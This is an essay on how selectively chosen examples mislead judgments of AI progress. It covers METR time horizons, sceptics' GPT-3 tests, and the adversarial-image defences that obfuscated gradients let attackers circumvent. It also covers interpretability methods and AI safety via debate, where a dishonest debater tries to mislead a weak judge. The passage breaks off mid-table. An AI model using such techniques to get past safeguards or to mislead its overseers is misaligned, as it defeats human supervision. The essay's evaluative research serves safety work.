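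When a demonstration disappoints people, it becomes a story about overconfidence. When one succeeds, it often leads to an ordinary product, and people forget that the first showing was ever a bold claim. Suppose that 40 out of 100 prominent demonstrations fail, and that writers later retell half the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will retell 20 failures and 6 successes, so their readers will put the failure rate at 77% instead of 40%. In general:

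odds of failure among retold cases = true odds of failure × (share of failures retold / share of successes retold)

Nobody knows the ratio in brackets. It could be below 1, since companies like to retell their successes. If it is between one-fifth and 5, a 77% failure rate among famous cases is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 94%.

To find the true failure rate, a researcher would have to list every prominent demonstration from some period before checking how any of them turned out. The list might include every demonstration that made the front page of one of five named newspapers between 1950 and 2015. The researcher would record each claim in its original wording and write a rule for what counts as success within, say, ten years. Two people would then apply the rule separately and report where they disagreed. Even then, ten failures in a sample of twenty would only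 place the true rate between about 30% and 70%.

The rule for success would need to specify which claim is being judged, because one demonstration can support several. The Georgetown researchers abandoned the 1954 program's method, and Dostert's forecast of three to five years was wrong, but computers now translate ordinary Russian. The demonstration would therefore count as a failure if the claim was about the method, but as a success if the claim was that machine translation was possible.

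Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a demonstration. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that the main reason people now deny that SHRDLU understood anything is that its approach failed in more general situations. If symbolic programs had later passed for human in conversation, people would probably cite the same transcript as an early example of machine understanding. The essay considers the researchers' optimism overconfident but not unreasonable, given what they knew.

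### What followed GPT-2 and GPT-3

Early examples from GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested a breadth that later models turned out to have. GPT-2's unicorn story was the best of ten attempts, but OpenAI also reported that the model could make some attempt at translating, summarising and answering questions without special training for any of these tasks. With GPT-3, OpenAI used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. Changing the examples was enough to switch the model to arithmetic or grammar correction.

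GPT-3 did many of these tasks badly, so a reader in 2020 had good reason to doubt it. The examples were better evidence about the method, and people can now check that against tests that the models' developers did not write. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has one of the longest-running series. Its main measure is the time horizon, which it calculates in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
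2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, a model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks.

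The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

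Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon at GPT-2's release would have been roughly two seconds. Cotra gives METR's estimates for two later Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

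| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The later figures are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too low. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue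 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. However, a doubling does not always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

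METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they can't show on their own that a model's abilities are broad. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, lists that model's score as 152. The model ranked second of 148 at its release in November 2025 and now ranks 61st of 240. The best score is now 173.

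The points have no natural unit, but results on individual benchmarks show what changed. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of a set of chess puzzles, and the best model now solves 79%. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 5%. A later Anthropic model reached 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*), and the best score is now 100%.

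Progress has still been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these areas, where a computer can check answers automatically and so supply endless feedback for training. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

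*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on test tasks with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that the test horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from his method, since he estimated the test horizons from Epoch's index, not METR's direct measurements. But his explanation is plausible. Researchers can score a task automatically only if success is clear-cut, and in much office work it isn't. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

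The breadth that the early examples suggested was therefore real. One kind of model, trained first to predict text and then trained further, now does useful work in a very wide range of subjects, though its reliability still varies a good deal between them.

### What set these models apart from SHRDLU

One difference a reader in 2020 could have noticed between GPT-3 and SHRDLU was that outsiders could choose GPT-3's inputs, for example by playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of it. Nobody outside MIT could have tested SHRDLU in 1971, even through someone with access. Access to GPT-3 was still uneven. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests to test the model while giving access to journalists. A colleague who had access ran their tests for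 them.

The same GPT-3 model also handled every task, and a user only had to change the prompt to switch between them. Winograd had to write new definitions and procedures for anything he wanted SHRDLU to discuss. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and found that scores generally rose with size, whereas Winograd had only one program.

None of these features is enough without the others. People could type anything to ELIZA, but it had no way of getting better at answering. Chess programs improved for decades as computers got faster, and outsiders could play against them, but they only played chess. GPT-3 combined open inputs, many tasks and improvement with scale, which made it much more promising than SHRDLU.

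This explanation comes from hindsight, though. GPT-3 and SHRDLU also differ in computing power and funding, and they were built half a century apart, so two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. A trend can also level off. Measuring how well these three features predict success would require the kind of fair sample described above, including methods that had all three and still stalled.

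### Lists of things GPT-3 could not do

Sceptics also publish demonstrations, which show systems failing. *GPT-3, Bloviator* describes GPT-3 in its subtitle as having "no idea what it's talking about". In one example, the prompt is a story in which someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

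Marcus and Davis published the full set of 157 tests, from August 2020, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always giving its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and tried them on AI Dungeon first. When the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it.

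Dropping prompts could greatly change GPT-3's measured success rate. Suppose three prompts were dropped for every one kept, and GPT-3 would have answered all the dropped ones well. Its success rate on all the prompts written would then have been about 86% instead of 45%. Without the total number of prompts written, nobody can say how far the true rate was from either figure.

The list still helps in interpreting particular answers. In the juice story, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in hospital when the added liquid was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all of these as successes. Since the model also predicted death from grape juice, it may have been predicting harm regardless of the liquid. The grape juice failure therefore weakens the evidence from the successes, much as the transparent bag did for the popcorn story.

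### How later models did on the same items

Marcus had published a similar set of problems that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many cookies there are if each of two plates holds one. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-3 handled all of them well. The prompt described the model as Stephen Hawking, who answers questions "clearly and correctly". It contained no information about cookies, but it probably led the model to imitate a careful speaker instead of a careless one.

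In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and gave them to a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied that by retesting only the prompts GPT-3 had failed, Alexander could detect improvement but not deterioration.

Their objection is stronger than it may look, because GPT-3's answers partly depended on chance. A model that never changed and had a 45% chance of getting each prompt right on any attempt would get about 30 right if someone retested only its 70 failures. On six prompts, it would get at least four right about a quarter of the time.

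Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole list, without the duplicates, on the version of June 2022. Some answers got better and others got worse:

| Prompt | Answer in 2020 | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies (failure) | It won't taste great but will probably be fine (flawed) |
| Flour soaked by rain | Dry it out (failure) | Buy more (success) |
| Six frogs on a log; two leave and three join | Seven (success) | Five (failure) |
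| Why stirring hot coffee with a pen was a bad idea | The pen starts to melt (success) | The coffee spills everywhere (failure) |

Half of the 80 answers were successes, compared with 45% in 2020. Davis and Marcus called this a slight improvement, though they agreed that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The model still often failed on these prompts in 2022, but the results don't show whether it had become much better at them.

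A rerun on a current model would be weak evidence for a different reason. The prompts have been online since 2020, along with comments explaining what was wrong with many of the answers, so both may be in the model's training data.

### When a general fault has gone

Some sceptics have concluded from a model's failures that its method will never succeed, but later results have weakened that conclusion. Later models did far better on the renamed block puzzles that GPT-4 failed, and on large puzzles like those in "The Illusion of Thinking". Sceptics have usually been right, however, about the faults of particular models.

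When someone reports that a newer model passes their list, they can also fairly reply that this doesn't show the underlying fault is gone, just as SHRDLU's success on its own dialogue didn't show that it understood English. Davis and Marcus pointed out that nothing in machine learning guarantees that a newer model will solve everything an older one could.

A new prompt may fix a model's failures on published examples without fixing the underlying problem. Douglas Hofstadter had published absurd questions that GPT-3 answered as if they made sense. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* showed that GPT-3 could often spot such questions if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Odd but sensible questions would test this, because GPT-3 should answer them normally if it can spot nonsense,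 and with "yo be real" if it is only spotting unusual questions.

Both sides in this dispute admitted picking their examples. The reply to Hofstadter included trick riddles that its author called "very cherry picked", having chosen ones that GPT-3 would probably get right. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis described his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

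Sceptics can't reasonably demand that a model never fail again before they accept that it has improved, because people make mistakes about everyday matters too. A fairer test would use new questions of the same kind that sceptics write themselves and keep private until the model has answered. Corrêa and colleagues did something close to this with their new planning problems. Their results are much better evidence that a general weakness had shrunk than any rerun of an old list of questions.

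The sceptics should also count how many questions they tried for each failure they found. In 2022 Davis posted most of the results he had collected, so he had not needed to search hard for failures. If finding a failure now takes five hundred attempts, the fault has become rare enough for many everyday uses, though it still matters to someone who needs the model never to make that mistake.

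## Alignment methods tested on examples their authors chose

A claim that an AI system will never make a certain mistake is a claim about its worst case, and the people who make such a claim are usually the first to test it. They choose the attacks, sample passages or questions, and outsiders try others later. Outsiders have now tested three kinds of safety work long enough to give each a track record: defences for image classifiers, methods for reading and steering the internal workings of language models, and debates between AI systems in front of a judge.

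### Defences that hid the gradient

In 2013 researchers showed that a neural network could mistake a photograph for something else after changes too small for a person to notice. Many people proposed defences, with the goal that the network should give the right answer for every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than a set limit. Few alignment proposals make a worst-case claim over a range defined so exactly.

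An attacker usually searches for a bad image by following the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. One step of the search is:

x′ = x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))

x is the list of pixel values, y is the correct label, L is the network's error, and α is the step size. The attacker uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, repeats the step many times, and moves back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Researchers then report the share of images that the network still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might find an image that the network mislabels where this one found none.

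A defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. Brightening a pixel slightly rarely changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell how to change the image. The attack fails and the defence looks excellent, although the images that fool the network still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such defences obfuscated gradient methods. Some add randomness instead of rounding, and others pass the image through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to be useful.

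Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around each of these obstacles. They handled rounding by running the defence as usual but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing, which is a close approximation because a rounded image looks much like the original. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They handled long chains of computation by restating the problem so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the chain.

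"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports attacks on nine defences against adversarial examples, all from papers accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The attacks broke six defences completely and one partly, and four of these seven fell to 0% accuracy. The researchers who proposed the defences had all run attacks of their own, but mostly attacks that needed a useful gradient.

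Athalye and colleagues took every defence of a certain type from one conference rather than picking weak ones, so seven out of nine is a real failure rate for such defences at that conference. Nine cases are too few to say much about published defences in general. If the nine were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed how to get past thirteen more defences. By then, researchers proposing defences knew about the problem, and these thirteen teams had tried to design attacks against their own methods. But Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the thirteen to illustrate particular mistakes, so their success against all of them doesn't show how often such defences fail.

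Croce and Hein (2020) ran a broader test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They ran the same four attacks on more than 50 published models, without adjusting them for any model. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

### What held up

The 2018 tests disproved several impressive accuracy claims, but two defences survived, and both used adversarial training. At every training step, the developers alter images to fool their own network and teach it the correct labels for them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best-known version had kept about 46% accuracy in its developers' own tests when attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, and the later bundle of attacks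 lowered this only to about 44%, so the original figure, though unimpressive, was accurate.

Other researchers improved on it with more data and larger networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under the same limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and estimated that people would score about 90% on such images.

A few defences come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. A small change to the original barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has a share p of the copies, nobody can change the answer by moving the image a distance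 of less than:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64. The share p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence but not with certainty.

The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if they make small changes to the image. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of a set of full-sized photographs at a distance of 0.5. Within that distance, an attacker could change one colour value in one pixel by half its full range, or change every value in the picture by about a third of a brightness level.

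Similarly, outside testers have repeatedly got past language model safeguards that held up in their developers' own tests.

### Labelling a neuron from its top examples

With image defences, everyone at least agrees on what a failure is. It is harder to say when someone has misread the inside of a network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's parts compute, often start with single neurons. For each token of text, a neuron produces a number called its activation. To label the neuron, a researcher follows a simple procedure:

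1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Pull out the ten or twenty passages with the highest activations.
3. Decide what they have in common and use that as the label.

Taking the twenty passages that activate a neuron most strongly is as selective as picking passages by hand. Twenty passages out of a million are only 0.002%, and the neuron may do other things in the rest. The top passages also depend on the collection. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of names. In a collection of recipes, its top passages would be lists of ingredients, and in sports reports they would be team line-ups. Someone who had only the recipes would call it an ingredients neuron and find no exception among the top twenty.

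In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the pattern a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the dataset used to test it. They ran a dataset of sentences through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and looked at which sentences most strongly activated a neuron in the final layer. Those sentences seemed to share a consistent pattern, but when the team used a different dataset, the same neuron's top sentences suggested a different pattern. The team traced the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences internally and partly to the fact that common text collections cover "only narrow slices of possible English sentences". They advised researchers to use several datasets.

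A researcher can easily test a neuron's label by using it to predict where the neuron will fire in new text and counting the errors. For many years, though, people often published only the examples that activated the neuron most strongly.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. To make the model more cheerful, say, a researcher collects prompts that show cheerfulness and prompts that don't, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a steering vector, v. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of it:

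h ← h + c · v

The multiplier c sets the strength. If it is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense.

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted GPT-2's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with affection. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk for a day to a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. Members of the public wrote their own prompts, so this was good evidence that the feature worked in a wide range of conversations. But Anthropic had picked that feature out of millions, so the demonstration could not show how well the others would steer the model.

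In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made vectors for about forty behaviours and measured the effect on each prompt separately. The effect varied a great deal, and on some prompts the vector pushed the model the wrong way. An average can hide this. If a vector makes a behaviour 30 percentage points more likely on 60% of prompts and 15 points less likely on the other 40%, its average effect is still a gain of 12 points.

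They also found that some of the apparent effect was unrelated to the behaviour. The tests were multiple-choice, and a vector could raise the score by making the model favour a particular answer letter. Vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours a reasonable change stopped them from working.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and mixes them together. To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

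h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with nearly all the a's equal to zero

Each direction a sparse autoencoder finds is called a feature. Researchers label it from the examples that activate it most strongly, as they would a neuron, or use it as a steering vector. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude was one of these. The published features were often easy to recognise, but a plausible label is weak evidence that the method has found something the network learned, because sparse autoencoders also yield features with plausible labels when trained on a network with random weights.

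Two sets of results in 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools. One used AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues built with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three marks, each out of 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction got zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average of about 0.9, while sparse autoencoders averaged under 0.2. Sparse autoencoders were also worse at detecting concepts than a method that takes the difference between two averages.

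In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training data. They compared a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the model's ordinary activations exceeds a threshold, with classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of requests, and the feature-based classifiers did worse. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

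These comparisons settle whether sparse autoencoders are the best way to produce or detect something the researcher can already name. They are weaker evidence about searching for things nobody has thought of, where prompts and probes don't help because someone must first decide what to ask for or supply labelled examples. The recognisable features had suggested that sparse autoencoders would be useful for both purposes, but researchers who tested them for the first found that they usually weren't useful for it.

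### Going back to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as a sparse autoencoder's features. Arora and Wu had both worked on AxBench.

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a much wider audience in October. In part of it, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits an example he once published himself. In 2019 he and Chris Olah studied an image network, InceptionV1, and found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read back. The example became a standard illustration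 of superposition. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw".

At best, the example could have shown that superposition can happen in such a network, and if Cammarata's new reading is right, it did not show that. Researchers had other reasons to take the idea seriously. Small artificial networks built to need superposition do use it, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, by the project's most generous measure.

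His own estimate is now very different. Based on "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are still unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things. In sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures, but he calls these samples relatively small.

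This is a claim about a rate, so it needs a random sample of neurons and a definition of "one job" fixed in advance. Cammarata admits that the number depends on the definition. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That might count as a single job with offshoots, or as three jobs under a stricter definition. He asks readers to treat the figure as a rough indication of how orderly networks are, which seems right. The jump from 1.7% to 90% also combines newer models, better tools and a different standard, so it can't show how much each contributed.

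*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who also worked on AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it did little to change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

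Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, just as someone could have good labels for nine out of ten words in a foreign language and still understand almost none of its books.

### Testing the labels

In November a team that included Cammarata published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model that read a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

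Random text makes this an easy test, because a judge can separate passages about Colorado from random ones without knowing whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable the judge's flags would be for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

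The team's other tests were harder. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the second test, they used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. A description based on a misleading set of top examples would probably fail the second test, but passing it shows only that the description captures one thing the neuron responds to. There may be others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

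They also reported that the model needed few of its neurons at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. When the team kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

An outside group tried this on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In every family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

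| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of active neurons that Goodfire's model needed also depended on which neurons were counted. The original test left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. The group also found a better selection that needed 12%.

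A person reading one label per second would need about 79 hours to read the labels for one token of the largest Gemma model. Software could pick out the most important ones, but there are so many that good labels for single neurons still leave most of the work undone. The group has announced a separate test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. When a neuron fires, it adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. The main example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". It does this for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron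 seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatic description of when it fires had not mentioned "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They counted how often a neuron did two things at the same moment, whereas Cammarata counted the functions a neuron pole has across all its strong activations, so their result does not confirm the 90% figure. A neuron with ten unrelated functions would add nothing to their 1% if it performed only one at a time.

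In their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined practical uses. They reported that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found for sparse autoencoders. Neurons need no such training, which is an advantage when there are no labelled examples.

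The *Neuron Persona Library* published every result instead of a selection. It pushed Qwen3-8B in both directions along the output vector of each of the model's 442,368 neurons and asked "Who are you?" each time. One reply was "I am a smallpox virus," which, printed alone, would make a memorable demonstration of what one neuron can do. The library also reports that the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%. The pushes were strong, starting at 1.25 times the usual size of the model's activations at the neuron's layer. The 3.9% figure covers all the neurons but only one prompt.

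The choice of prompts also matters in the wider debate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire by returning to the reasons for interpretability research, which include explaining unexpected behaviour and predicting it before it happens. Ordinary web text contains few examples of such behaviour. A set of labels could predict neuron activity very well on that text and still miss what a model does in situations its developers never imagined.

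Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to understand models completely by breaking them into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Success in this work is easier to judge because an investigator can sometimes check afterwards what caused the behaviour.

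### A debate over six pixels

The third line of work deals with questions too hard for a person to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In one example, about where to go on holiday, the first system recommends Bali. The second recommends Alaska and says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person could not have compared every destination in the world, but can judge whether the passport would arrive in time.

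Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win from some chess position. Checking this directly means examining every reply by Black, every answer to each reply, and so on. But if two perfect players take the two sides, a judge needs to watch only one game. Similarly, a judge with limited time could in principle settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The argument depends on both debaters playing perfectly.

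Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a judge, itself a neural network, to recognise a digit from only six of its 784 pixels, picked at random.
2. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit itself in advance to a false one.
3. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose freely but could not alter.
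4. After six pixels, the judge compared how well they fitted the two claimed digits, and the better fit won.

The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from random pixels, and sided with the truth 88.9% of the time after a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Some of this improvement came from giving the judge fewer options rather than from the arguments. On random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, but after a debate it chose between only two. Whenever the judge ranks the true digit above the other nine, it also ranks it above any one of them, so its accuracy on random pixels with two options would have been at least 59.4%, and probably much higher. A fairer baseline would give the judge the same two digits and six random pixels.

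The rules also protected the honest debater. A debater could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, but it could not make up a pixel, whereas people in an ordinary argument can say false things. The liar also had to name its digit first, so it could not switch later to whichever false digit best fitted the revealed pixels. The experiment showed that debate can help a weak judge in at least one setting, which was roughly all its authors needed it to show.

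*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examined the theory with a similarly simple model, in which debaters reveal one fact at a time to a judge who knows little. Even in this model, a debater could gain by confusing the judge or by stalling until time ran out.

### Judges who cannot read the story

The next experiments used people and ordinary language. Most drew on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, which simulates the gap in knowledge between an expert AI system and its human supervisor.

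In the earliest of these studies, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy when each debater had only one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) allowed longer debates between people. The debaters could quote the story under discussion, and between turns the judge could ask questions and say which way they were leaning. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. The failure of the short debates was therefore poor evidence that longer ones would fail.

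Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A program marked each quotation that really appeared in the story. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | Without the story or any help | After a debate |
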